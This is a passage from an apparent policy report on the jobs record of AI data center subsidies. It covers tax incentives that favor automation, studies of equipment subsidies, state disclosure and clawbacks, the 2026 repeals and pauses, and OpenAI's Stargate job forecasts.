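No study covers a full operating period of the largest AI campuses. Alvarez and colleagues' main estimates stop in 2020, the MIT data in 2023, and the data used by Hicks and by Bahar and Wright in 2024. Yue and Zeng's long-run estimates rely on counties that have hosted a data center for years, which rules out the newest sites. At the end of 2024, Meta had barely broken ground on its Louisiana campus, and the first buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were still under construction.

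The older results may not hold for much larger data centers. At the MIT ratio of 2.74 jobs per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus would bring 2,740 local jobs. But that ratio comes mostly from much smaller facilities, and a larger site can usually run with fewer guards, technicians and managers per server. Many of the new campuses are also in sparsely populated areas, where Yue and Zeng found negligible gains in jobs and wages.

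Construction could turn out differently where a company adds buildings to a large campus for many years. Thousands of workers could stay long enough to rent homes and support local businesses, which crews on a single building rarely do. In a small county that would be a large boom, and its effect on permanent employment will be visible only after construction ends.

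## Does subsidized capital replace workers?

Studies of host counties count jobs near a facility, so they can't show what happens to all the workers whose tasks the new equipment takes over, who may work for the firm that bought it or for a distant customer. A subsidy for equipment gives firms a reason to use fewer workers per unit of output, but it also lowers their costs, so they may sell more and hire. Economists have found cases of both effects.

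### How taxes tip the choice

Suppose a person will do a job for $40,000 a year after tax. A machine that could do the same job also costs $40,000 a year, made up of $30,000 in wear and the $10,000 after-tax return its investors require. Without taxes, the firm would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the tax system takes about 25.5 percent of what American employers spend on labor. It took about 10 percent of the return on equipment and software in the 2010s, and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. At the latest rates, the firm would pay:

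Worker: $40,000 ÷ (1 − 0.255) = $53,700

Machine: $30,000 + $10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = $40,500

The firm saves about $13,000 a year by choosing the machine, although both options use the same amount of resources. Most of that saving comes from the tax on labor. At the 20 percent tax rate on equipment in 2000, the machine would cost $42,500, and the firm would still choose it.

The labor figure consists mainly of payroll and income taxes, plus about three percentage points for benefits that workers value at less than their cost. Including the welfare payments people lose when they find work raises it to 33.5 percent. The capital figure combines taxes on companies and their investors with the deductions for equipment and interest. The formulas leave out sales and property taxes on equipment, so they describe a firm that a state has already exempted from both.

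Now suppose the only machine available would cost the firm $53,000 a year. The firm still chooses it and saves $700. The government loses about $12,000 a year in payroll and income taxes, and the worker has to find another job, probably at lower pay. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so" automation, because it displaces a worker and saves almost nothing. They argue that the machines a firm only barely decides to buy are always like this, but they don't claim that most automation is.

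### The 2025 write-off rules

Tax law normally requires firms to deduct the cost of equipment over several years. Since 2002, Congress has repeatedly let firms deduct much of the cost at once, a rule called bonus depreciation. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the tax on equipment and software since 2000 to these faster write-offs. A 2017 law let firms write off the full cost immediately through 2022, after which the share they could write off immediately shrank each year. A law signed in July 2025 permanently restored the full write-off for equipment acquired after January 19 of that year.

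Small firms can also use section 179 of the tax code, which now covers up to $2.5 million of equipment. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, contrasts this with the rules for education, which businesses effectively can't use if their owners are their only employees.

A faster write-off lets a firm deduct the cost of equipment sooner but doesn't change the total deduction. Take a $1 million server and a 21 percent corporate tax rate. Deductions spread evenly over five years save $42,000 a year, which at 5 percent interest is worth about $191,000 today. Deducting the full cost immediately saves $210,000, so the faster write-off is worth about $19,000, or 2 percent of the price. A 6 percent sales-tax exemption on the same server saves $60,000 in sales tax, but the firm can no longer deduct that tax, so the exemption is worth about $47,000.

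The write-off is expensive for the government because it applies to so much investment. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) cites a US Treasury estimate that the 2017 version would cost $285 billion between 2019 and 2028. Firms that borrow benefit more because they also deduct the interest. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the tax on equipment bought with debt and written off immediately is slightly below zero, so the government is giving the firm a small subsidy.

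### The estimate of 4 percent more jobs

Acemoglu and colleagues also calculated which tax rates would be best if the government had to raise the same revenue. Their rule is to tax most heavily whatever responds least to taxation. For capital, it is:

t ÷ (1 − t) = m ÷ e

Here t is the tax rate, and e is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply rises when the after-tax return rises 1 percent. The term m measures how much the government needs the money, and their results imply a value of about 0.236. They set e at 0.65 for capital, which gives a tax of about 27 percent. For labor they set e at 0.7, which alone would give a similar rate. But people who lose jobs tend to suffer lasting income losses, so employment is already lower than it should be, and adjusting for this lowers the best tax on labor to about 18 percent.

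Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by 4.02 percent, or more than six million jobs in an economy with about 160 million workers. Much of that gain comes from cheaper labor, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs automation has destroyed. If tax rates stayed at their 2010s levels and a special tax stopped firms from automating any task where the saving was below about 10 percent, employment would rise by 1.14 percent.

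The least certain number in the calculation is the elasticity of capital supply, set at 0.65. Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick, two economists whose comments were published with the paper, both thought this might be too low. Katz pointed out that investors can move their money abroad. Zwick cited estimates of 6 to 14, based on how investment responded to earlier write-offs. With an elasticity of 2 and the same m, the formula gives an optimal tax rate on capital of about 11 percent, which is close to the actual rate in the 2010s and leaves little case for taxing machines more heavily.

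Acemoglu replied that the response of total savings to taxes is what matters here, and that it may be weak even if firms' demand for equipment responds strongly. He accepted that the evidence is noisy. Restrepo added that the gains held up with higher elasticities. It seems safest to treat the 4.02 percent as one point in a wide range. Zwick was more confident in the direction of the result than in its size.

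### Other objections to the tax argument

Some critics deny that the tax code favors machines at all. Watson wrote *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment, in response to a shorter MIT report by the same three economists. He argues that firms already deduct wages immediately, so an immediate write-off for machines only gives both the same treatment. That is true of the corporate income tax, but the gap in the example above comes from payroll and personal income taxes on wages, which don't apply to machines.

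Watson also argues that a full write-off cuts the tax on an investment that just breaks even to zero, and that zero is the right rate because investment eventually raises wages. If the tax is zero, Acemoglu and colleagues' 5 percent overstates the tax on such machines, and the gap between it and the tax on labor is wider than they thought. Watson therefore disagrees with them about whether the gap does harm.

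*How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technology, objects that payroll taxes come out of wages and so don't make workers more expensive to hire. In the example, the person would accept less than $40,000 and the employer's cost wouldn't rise. This would be fully true only if people worked just as much at any wage. The studies that Acemoglu and colleagues rely on find that wages have some effect on how much people work, so workers and employers probably share the cost of the tax.

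So-so automation is profitable for the firm that adopts it, while the government and the displaced worker bear the loss. ITIF's further objection, that companies wouldn't keep buying unprofitable machines, therefore doesn't apply. ITIF's better argument is that investment in equipment also benefits other companies, for example by spreading new methods. James Poterba raised the same possibility when economists discussed the paper at Brookings. If these benefits are large, a low tax on equipment could be justified even though it displaces some workers.

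Even economists who accept the theory doubt that a government could tax only the wrong kind of automation. Katz noted that tax law can distinguish buildings from software but not one use of software from another. Zwick described consultants who already help firms relabel parts of buildings as equipment to get faster write-offs, and he expected similar relabeling under an automation tax. Acemoglu agreed that the tax's practicality needed rethinking and suggested instead cutting the excessive subsidy to capital and reducing payroll taxes.

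### Firms that received subsidies for equipment

In the model, cheaper equipment displaces workers, but most studies of firms that received such subsidies find that the firms hired more people.

*Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) examines EU-funded grants for new machinery at small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers between 1994 and 2018. A typical grant was €80,000 and covered 15 to 35 percent of the cost of equipment such as robots and computer-controlled cutting machines. Officials rejected about 15 percent of applications. The study compares winners with rejected applicants that had similar chances of winning, which the researchers estimated by using software to analyze the officials' written evaluations.

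Winning a grant raised employment by 23 percent and also raised revenue, but it didn't change productivity or the mix of skills in the workforce. In their applications, 74 percent of firms mentioned expansion, and only 14 percent gave reasons related to their workforce. One piston maker bought a robotic arm and a cutting machine because its old equipment couldn't make the pistons its customers wanted, and the firm grew even though the arm took over some tasks.

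These results may not apply to larger subsidies. The grants paid for modest upgrades at firms that made specialized goods in small batches, and Hirvonen and colleagues warn that mass producers might use new machines differently. The officials also tried to turn down projects that the money wouldn't affect, while American data center exemptions generally have no such screening.

Curtis and colleagues found a similar pattern in American factories after Congress introduced bonus depreciation. The rule most benefits firms that would otherwise have to deduct the cost of their equipment slowly. The researchers compared the third of plants that benefited most with the rest, using confidential census data from 1997 to 2011. By 2011, the first group had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more workers, relative to the others. The number of production workers, who are most likely to lose their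 jobs to machines, increased by 11.5 percent.

They estimate that about 90 percent of the gain in production jobs came from lower costs, which let plants produce more. Productivity did not rise, and average pay per worker fell by 2.7 percent because the plants hired more young and less educated people. Tax Foundation's *Bonus Depreciation Helps Disadvantaged Workers* uses what appears to be this study to argue that fears about automation are misplaced.

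Three of the same economists, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, studied local labor markets and found that bonus depreciation raised employment at a cost of about $53,000 per job, well below that of most project subsidies in earlier sections. Less reassuringly, their results also imply that firms become more willing to replace workers with machines over time.

The clearest evidence of replacement comes from *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, 2018), a study of the section 179 rule for small firms. The federal limit rose from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010, but states differed in how far they followed it for their own taxes. Tuzel and Zhang compared eligible firms with ineligible larger ones as state limits changed, using government data on more than 800 occupations at 1.2 million workplaces.

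When a state raised its limit on immediate tax deductions for equipment by $250,000, eligible firms cut routine jobs, such as bank tellers and assembly-line workers, by 6 percent over the next three years. They increased skilled jobs, such as managers and engineers, by about 3.5 percent. Total employment barely changed. In the published version, Tuzel and Zhang (2021) report that firms hired the skilled workers immediately but cut the routine jobs after a delay of up to two years, so a first-year job count would include only the gains.

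Bhardwaj and Mukherjee (2025), in *Government Investment Stimulus and Household Balance Sheet Externalities*, followed individual workers through the same changes. Each $100,000 increase in a state's limit raised a routine worker's chance of being laid off within three years by 0.57 percentage points relative to other workers in the state, or about 9 percent above the usual risk. They found no increase in the number of workers who took up retraining.

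| Study | Subsidy | Total employment | Which workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirvonen and colleagues | Grants for machinery, Finland | 23 percent higher | No change in the mix of skills |
| Curtis and colleagues | Faster write-offs, US factories | 9.5 percent higher | Production workers up 11.5 percent |
| Tuzel and Zhang | Higher write-off limits, small US firms | No clear change | Routine jobs down 6 percent, skilled jobs up 3.5 percent |

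The kind of equipment may explain much of the difference. The Finnish grants and the American write-offs mostly paid for factory machines that need operators. Tuzel and Zhang measured investment by counting computers, which are good at the rule-based work that tellers and clerks do. Hirvonen and colleagues found that Finnish firms and industries that invested more in information technology employed more educated workers, but the link was much weaker for machinery. AI servers are more like the computers Tuzel and Zhang counted than like factory machines.

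All three studies compare firms with one another, so a subsidized firm that takes customers from a rival looks like a success even if the rival lays off as many people as the firm hires. Curtis and colleagues found similar gains across whole industries within states, which rules out some of this displacement. But they also cite research in which firms that bought industrial robots hired more people while employment in the surrounding area fell, because those firms took business from others that relied more on labor. Katz, however, mentioned French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, probably because the rivals that lost business were abroad.

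In a rare test of making automation more expensive, South Korea reduced a tax credit for investment in it, a change often called the first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that a study of the policy suggested it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

### Work displaced far from the data center

A factory robot is usually in the same building as the workers it might replace. With AI, the servers may be in Virginia, the company using them in Chicago, and the call center that loses work in Ohio or the Philippines.

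The subsidy affects the company in Chicago only if it makes computing cheaper. Suppose subsidies cut the price of an AI service by 5 percent. If the service does the work of a $53,700 employee for $20,000 a year, the subsidy saves the company about $1,000 a year, but the company would have bought the service anyway. The subsidy changes the decision only when the service costs about as much as the employee, which is the so-so case. Subsidies would matter more if they led to computing capacity that nobody would otherwise have built, but state exemptions probably add little capacity, since they mostly influence which state gets the data center.

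The effect of AI on a job depends on how much of the job it can do. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) explain that when a technology takes over most of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, demand for those workers falls sharply. When it takes over only a few, workers spend the time they save on their other tasks, and demand may fall less or even rise. AI could therefore help a lawyer who uses it to search documents but eliminate the job of someone who only searches documents.

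The evidence is unsettled. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed open to AI, including software developers, teachers and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

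In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not lose ground. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work rather than to help them do it.

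Both results could be right. The studies cover different countries, and people starting their careers are a small share of all workers, so a large drop among them can leave the average almost unchanged. Rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies after a hiring boom could also have caused the American decline, although it remained when the researchers excluded those companies. The data in both studies end by 2025, before companies had access to the most capable systems now available. They are weak evidence about what those systems will do, including whether they will cause the large job losses that some AI company leaders forecast.

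Firm-level evidence is more favorable, as it was for machinery. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research showing that companies investing in AI grew, mainly by developing new products. They also cite two case studies in which AI tools helped less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. But a growing company can take business from others, and a tool that helps novices catch up may also let an employer hire fewer experts.

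Some economists think automation could harm the wider economy even when every firm acts sensibly. Faivre and Cen describe a 2026 argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that a firm that lays off workers saves their wages, while other firms lose the money those workers would have spent. Since no firm bears the full cost, each automates too much, and a tax on automation could correct this. ITIF replies to arguments of this kind that savings from automation lower prices, leaving customers with more to spend elsewhere. Neither argument settles the empirical question of how quickly that spending creates jobs, and for whom.

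### What a national account would include

A national account would start with the jobs at the data center, add the jobs that computing creates among its users, and subtract the jobs it destroys among them. The numbers below are invented to show how such an account works.

| Item | Host county | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| People working at the data center | +200 | +200 |
| Workers taken from other local employers and never replaced | −80 | −80 |
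| Jobs cut by customers that use the computing | 0 | −2,000 |
| Jobs added by customers that grow because of it | 0 | +1,300 |
| Jobs that come from lower prices and higher profits | 0 | +500 |
| Total | +120 | −80 |

The county correctly reports a gain of 120 jobs while the country loses 80. If customers added 1,500 jobs instead of 1,300, the country would gain 120 as well. The national total depends almost entirely on the last three items, which nobody has measured for any data center. A customer may also use several data centers, so even a company that knows how many jobs it cut couldn't easily attribute those cuts to one data center.

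The account would need to cover several years, because the firms Tuzel and Zhang studied hired first and cut jobs later. It would also need to include public money. When someone earning the wage in the first example loses a job and doesn't find another, the government loses about $12,000 a year in tax. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the government also spends about $4,900 more a year on benefits and other support. A state that waives sales tax on servers doesn't count either amount as a cost of the exemption, and much of the loss falls on the federal government or on other states.

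Finally, the account would have to exclude any job changes that would have happened without the subsidy. If an exemption only moves a data center from Ohio to Georgia, its customers cut and add the same jobs either way. An official who uses Santos Filho's defense to credit a subsidy with the jobs that computing makes possible elsewhere also has to count against it the jobs that the same computing eliminates.

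## Who checks the job promises, and what happens when they fail?

Nobody has counted the jobs that any data center adds and removes nationwide. Most states don't even manage to check whether a subsidized company hired as many people as it promised, which is much easier. That check depends on the public knowing who made the promise, a legal minimum worth enforcing, published job counts, an audit, and a clawback that recovers the money if the company falls short.

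### Secrecy agreements

Companies often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a site. They also give projects code names and work through subsidiaries, according to Stateline's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025). Companies have ordinary business reasons for this, such as keeping landowners from raising prices and rivals from learning their expansion plans. But residents can't question a job forecast until the deal is nearly done, and even then they may not know whose forecast it is.

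In Arizona, Pima County staff signed such an agreement for a data center near Tucson, code-named Project Blue. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell 290 acres to the developer, although the public had not been told which company would use the site. Reporters then found a county document that named Amazon Web Services. In August, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the land.

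The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, wants cities to make developers disclose hiring plans, wages, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs. But it points out that some developers apply for permits before they have a tenant. These developers could hardly provide this information, because the tenant will decide how many people work there.

### Job thresholds

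Most state minimums are so low that a large operator should meet them easily. They range from about 5 to 100 jobs, and some states set no number. Wyoming requires only jobs "appropriate to size," according to a comparison of state rules by the Utah Legislature. Virginia is among the stricter states, requiring 50 jobs that pay more than 150 percent of the local average wage.

Pennsylvania's data center tax break has a typical rule that, in larger counties, a company must eventually invest at least $100 million and create at least 45 jobs (Huangpu and Caruso 2026, *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa*). Most states wrote their rules when data centers were far smaller, so virtually every new one now qualifies (LeRoy and Tarczynska 2025, *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, Good Jobs First).

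A low threshold is easy for a state to check, and a company that must create only 45 jobs has no reason to promise 13,000, as Foxconn did in Wisconsin. But officials seldom announce the threshold. They announce a forecast that includes construction workers and suppliers, and no law requires the company to meet it.

### What states publish

Good Jobs First (2025) reported in November that 36 states gave data centers tax breaks, but only 11 named the companies that received them. Fewer still published what each tax break was worth, and no state provided both the estimated and the actual number of jobs. Illinois, for example, lists the jobs promised at each project, while Virginia publishes a statewide total of the jobs that operators report, so a reader can't compare promised jobs with actual jobs in either state.

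Poor disclosure of job results is an old problem. Pew Charitable Trusts (2010) described an earlier Good Jobs First survey that ranked Ohio among the four best states for disclosure, even though Ohio published its deals with each company but not whether the companies had created the promised jobs. States have since become more open about subsidies in general. Good Jobs First's *Financial Exposure*, a later rating of up to five major programs in each state, found that 48 states and the District of Columbia disclosed at least some data on subsidized companies. Disclosure of data center exemptions lags behind, probably because companies claim them purchase by purchase and no agency has to issue a payment.

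Many states don't publish even the total cost of their data center tax breaks. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists 14 of them: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. A year earlier, LeRoy and Tarczynska had counted 12. Iowa was then among the states that disclosed the cost, but it reports only every five years, and its latest figure, $151 million, was from 2020. According to the local radio station WRHI (2026), South Carolina used to include data center costs in a state tax report but no longer discloses them anywhere.

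Good Jobs First argues that most of these states are breaking a public accounting rule. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private body, sets the standards that states and many local governments follow in their annual financial reports. Its Statement No. 77, issued in 2015, requires governments to disclose the revenue they lose through tax abatements, which it defines as agreements to give up tax revenue in return for the recipient's promise to do something that benefits the public. LeRoy and Tarczynska think data center exemptions meet this definition because operators agree to invest or hire in exchange for the tax break.

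That reading seems right for states that make each operator sign an agreement, but less so where any qualifying buyer gets the exemption automatically, since there may be no agreement to disclose. The board also can't punish a state that ignores the rule, and even a state that follows it fully doesn't have to publish how many jobs each company created.

Some agencies can't publish the cost because nobody collects the figures. Utah once required buyers to report purchases that were exempt from sales tax. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Mystery price tag* (2026) reports that the legislature dropped that rule in 2009, partly because inconsistent reporting made the totals unreliable. Lawmakers were thinking about factories and chip equipment at the time, not AI data centers. They told the state's tax commission to produce annual estimates instead, but the commission says it can't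 do so for exemptions that only a few companies use, including the one for data centers.

Indiana's analysts gave a similar reason in 2024, saying that publishing the cost would reveal confidential information about the few companies that had claimed the exemption. These privacy rules make sense for a small business whose competitors could otherwise work out its tax bill. For data centers, they protect some of the world's largest companies, and the public can learn less about an exemption when fewer companies share it.

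Pennsylvania names the recipients of its exemption but doesn't know how much the exemption costs. The state used to pay qualifying operators a refund, capped at $5 million when the program began in 2016 and at $7 million from 2019. In 2021 lawmakers removed the cap and turned the refund into an exemption. The state had a record of each refund it paid, but neither the buyer nor the seller has to report an exempt purchase. Officials have since estimated the exemption's cost for fiscal year 2026–27 three times, at $89 million in 2022, $45 million in 2025 and $188 million in 2026.

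Tom Wolf, the governor who signed the 2021 change, told reporters it would attract construction jobs. He said others had probably asked for it too, but he thought it was a good idea and would "take credit for it."

### Audits and clawbacks

A company's own report is weak evidence unless someone checks it. Pennsylvania operators must keep payroll records that the state's revenue department can examine, so the department could verify the 45 jobs even though it can't total the cost. Texas found six breaches in its 20 audits, which suggests that states that never check may be missing many shortfalls.

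When a company misses its job target, the state's options depend on when it pays the subsidy. Wisconsin owed Foxconn credits only after the company had hired and invested, so the state had little to recover when Foxconn didn't build the promised factory. With a sales-tax exemption, the company saves money when it buys its servers, perhaps years before its hiring deadline. If the company then falls short, the state has to collect the tax it waived.

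States sometimes recover money. General Motors received about $60 million in Ohio tax credits for its car plant in Lordstown and agreed in return to keep the plant running until at least 2027. It closed the plant in 2019. The next year the state's tax credit authority ordered the company to repay $28 million and spend $12 million on training and other projects in the area. The cash repayment was less than half of the credits, but the plant had operated for about a decade under the agreements, so full repayment might have been excessive.

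Lordstown was an easy case to prove because everyone could see that the plant had shut. A shortfall is harder to notice when a data center employs 15 people instead of the promised 20.

Governments can also rewrite the target. Wisconsin cut Foxconn's target and the credits available to it, while Switch kept its tax exemption after Michigan rewrote its target.

Public records don't show how often states enforce clawbacks against data centers. Measuring that would require the number of jobs promised, the number delivered and the money recovered for each project, and no state publishes even the first two together.

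### Why officials gain little from checking

Governors win votes when they announce a project, before the company has hired anyone. The job promises are checked years later, and the results can bring governors little except bad news. By the time a Texas operator's five-year deadline passes, the governor who celebrated the project may have left office. A successor who exposes a broken promise has to explain why the state is fighting a local employer, and the employer may threaten to cut the jobs it did create.

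Publishing the results is riskier still, because voters can use them against the government as well as the company. If the company broke its promise, the officials who believed it look careless. Other states have little encouragement to calculate their returns, because the few that have done so lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they give up in data center exemptions, according to the Good Jobs First summary in beSpacific's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*.

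Agencies that recruit companies and also collect their job reports, as Virginia's does, have a conflict of interest too. Their staff may handle the reports honestly, but they have no reason to look for a shortfall.

Some officials do gain from checking job promises. Tony Evers defeated the governor who had signed the Foxconn deal, and he could present a smaller contract as a saving. Legislative auditors, such as Virginia's JLARC, don't announce projects, so they have no project of their own to defend. A state that wants reliable job counts would do better to assign the counting to officials who had no part in the deal than to the agency that made it.

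### What states changed in 2026

Voters began paying attention to data centers before most states had improved their records. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills this year to repeal or restrict data center subsidies, and eight states passed such bills, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Only Maine repealed all of its data center subsidies. CBPP is a left-leaning think tank that wants the subsidies repealed.

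| State | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Lawmakers repealed all data center subsidies; the governor vetoed a moratorium on large data centers | Subsidies ended, construction still allowed |
| Illinois | Governor ordered a pause in June | New tax breaks on hold |
| Ohio, Massachusetts | Governors paused the programs | Paused, with no permanent change in the law |
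| Arizona | Lawmakers suspended the exemption | Paused for three years |
| Pennsylvania | House voted for repeal; the Senate never agreed | Exemption in force |
| Virginia | Senate sought repeal; the final budget taxed electricity instead | Exemption in force |
| Washington | Lawmakers ended the exemption for replacement servers | Governor proposes ending the rest |
| Texas, Georgia | Officials reviewed the costs | Exemptions in force |

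Maine's moratorium would have been the first statewide ban of its kind, blocking construction of data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. For a state that mainly objects to paying, repealing subsidies is a more direct remedy, because companies can still build at their own expense. Maine also risked less with a moratorium than most states would, because it has few data centers and so had little investment to lose.

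In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker raised the idea of pausing new data center tax breaks in his February budget address, but lawmakers finished their spring session without meaningful action. *Future data center tax breaks on hold* (Raju, 2026) reported that he ordered the pause less than a week later. The program had grown from six projects in 2020 to 27 by 2024. A governor can lift such a pause as easily as he imposed it, and the 34 projects that already had agreements by 2025 account for much of the cost.

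Pennsylvania came closer to repeal. The House voted for it in June with support from both parties, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). Kyle Mullins, who supported repeal, said his home county alone had proposals for 16 data centers. But the July budget kept the exemption, which is projected to cost about $2 billion by mid-2031. Lawmakers added only a rule that data centers using more than 10 megawatts must disclose their energy and water use, according to Huangpu's *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched* (2026).

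Each party blamed the other. The Democratic leader of the House said Senate Republicans had no interest in regulating data centers, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the Republican leader of the Senate as saying that Democrats had "shredded" a Republican-backed bill. Caruso, Huangpu and White (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* that by late October the session was ending with data centers among its unfinished business. On November 2, Liber, Ramm and colleagues (2026), in *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption*, still described repeal as possible and mapped 16 locations with exemption certificates.

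Virginia's Senate also wanted repeal. Its compromise with the House kept the exemption and added a tax on data centers' electricity (Bloomberg Government, *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers*, June 2026). The tax can raise up to $600 million a year, less than a third of the $1.9 billion the exemption saved operators in fiscal 2025. Operators reach that limit when they use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Senators have promised to keep seeking repeal (Andrews, 2026).

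In Washington State, lawmakers had already ended the tax break on replacement servers, a change the governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year. On November 30, Governor Bob Ferguson announced that his next budget would end the last exemption, which covers new facilities, and raise more than $25 million a year (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). He also wants to forbid state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers. The legislature has to approve the plan. A coalition of more than 100 groups said it fell far short because it didn't stop construction, while Republican senator Drew MacEwen said it told companies that "business is not welcome here" (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, 2026).

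The states with the largest known losses have changed their exemptions least. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to pause the state's data center exemption while it was studied, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. A state evaluation the next year found that most data center activity would have come without the exemption, yet Georgia's was still one of the largest in the country in late 2026. Texas senators questioned their state's exemption this year, but the legislature does not meet in regular session until January 2027.

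### Budget losses, electricity bills or missing jobs

Missing jobs seem to have mattered least in decisions to end subsidies. According to CBPP, the reasons lawmakers gave were lost revenue, weak protection for communities, higher energy costs for consumers and environmental damage. Ferguson put affordable electricity first among his priorities. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, said the state's compromise would ensure that the industry "does not drive up costs for Virginia families."

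The disclosure rules that Pennsylvania and Utah adopted this year, and those Ferguson has proposed, also would not show how many people a data center employs compared with what its owner promised. Pennsylvania requires reports on energy and water, Utah requires them on water, and Ferguson's plan would require reports on both. Only Ferguson's plan addresses the secrecy around deals.

Jobs probably stayed in the background because the promises were small. Few voters will feel cheated by a company that promised to hire 45 people and did so. Officials promoted the construction jobs more heavily, but most of those jobs arrived, and the unions whose members hold them still defend the industry. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, supports some regulation but warned that measures such as a moratorium could harm economic growth.

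Anger about lost revenue is hard to separate from anger about electricity and water, because the two grew together. Greg Vitali, who sponsored a Pennsylvania bill to repeal the tax break for data centers, objected to their environmental damage but also said the state no longer needed to attract them, since "they seem to be springing up just fine." In a poll that spring, 64 percent of Pennsylvanians saw data centers as a problem. Some of the industry's critics cared little about the tax break itself. Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania called repeal the bare minimum. She said her group wanted clean energy and consumer protection, but that "repealing a sales tax does none of that."

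In November, four Republican state senators in Pennsylvania lost their seats. One of the winners, Brian Wrightson, called data centers the biggest issue in the northeast of the state, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center disgust played big role in state Senate flip* (2026). Wrightson's explanation of his own victory is weak evidence, and Republicans did badly across the country that month. Still, it suggests that an official can now lose votes over data centers, which governors had long treated as good news.

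This year's changes only partly support critics' frequent claim that these subsidies last because their costs stay hidden. Nine states are known to have cut, paused or restricted their subsidies: the six in the table that did so, plus Alabama, Nebraska and Oregon. Only Alabama is among the 14 states that don't publish the cost. If disclosure made no difference, you would expect about three of the nine to be. But with so few states, the gap could be chance, and legislators who worry about costs may be the ones who demand disclosure.

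Publishing a subsidy's cost also isn't enough to end it. Texas, Virginia and Georgia each report losing more than $1 billion a year to their data center exemptions, but all three kept them. By then, a large industry, construction unions and local governments in each state depended on the exemption. In North Carolina, which doesn't publish the cost, a bill to repeal the data center subsidy became one to repeal a property tax break for solar energy.

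Voters responded mostly to costs they could see, such as higher electricity bills and construction near their homes, whereas the tax exemption doesn't appear on their bills. Texas may offer a clearer test of whether the exemption's cost also matters in January, when lawmakers return to a new and probably higher estimate of it.

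## How has the frontier AI buildout been justified and subsidized?

The companies building the largest AI campuses have announced far more jobs than any state's tax exemption requires. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI launched a venture called Stargate with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, planning to spend $500 billion over four years on AI data centers in the United States. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI forecast "hundreds of thousands of American jobs" but gave no time period and didn't separate construction from permanent work. The White House posted the same day that the investment would create 100,000 jobs "almost immediately," according to AIN's *OpenAI, SoftBank, and Oracle launch Stargate* (2025). Six months later, OpenAI said the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had created "thousands" of jobs.

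### The method behind the job figures

Four months before the launch, OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) used IMPLAN, the same input-output software as the state studies, to forecast the effects of one 5-gigawatt campus costing $100 billion in each of 12 states. OpenAI also showed the estimates to the White House before the launch, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. The forecast assumed 14,000 construction workers and 80 permanent staff per 100 megawatts, or 4,000 permanent staff in all. For Ohio, the model converted the 14,000 construction workers into 42,769 jobs and the 4,000 permanent staff into 41,050.

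OpenAI's Ohio forecast implies about ten jobs in total for each permanent one, compared with three or four in the forecasts for Georgia, Virginia and Nebraska. The main reason is that OpenAI expected to spend $28 billion a year running the campus, or $7 million per employee. Per million dollars of spending, the Ohio forecast includes only 1.3 outside jobs, about a quarter of the Nebraska figure. The total therefore depends on how much of the $28 billion would stay in Ohio, and OpenAI didn't itemize that spending. OpenAI also labeled the operating totals "net new jobs," although they are gross figures.

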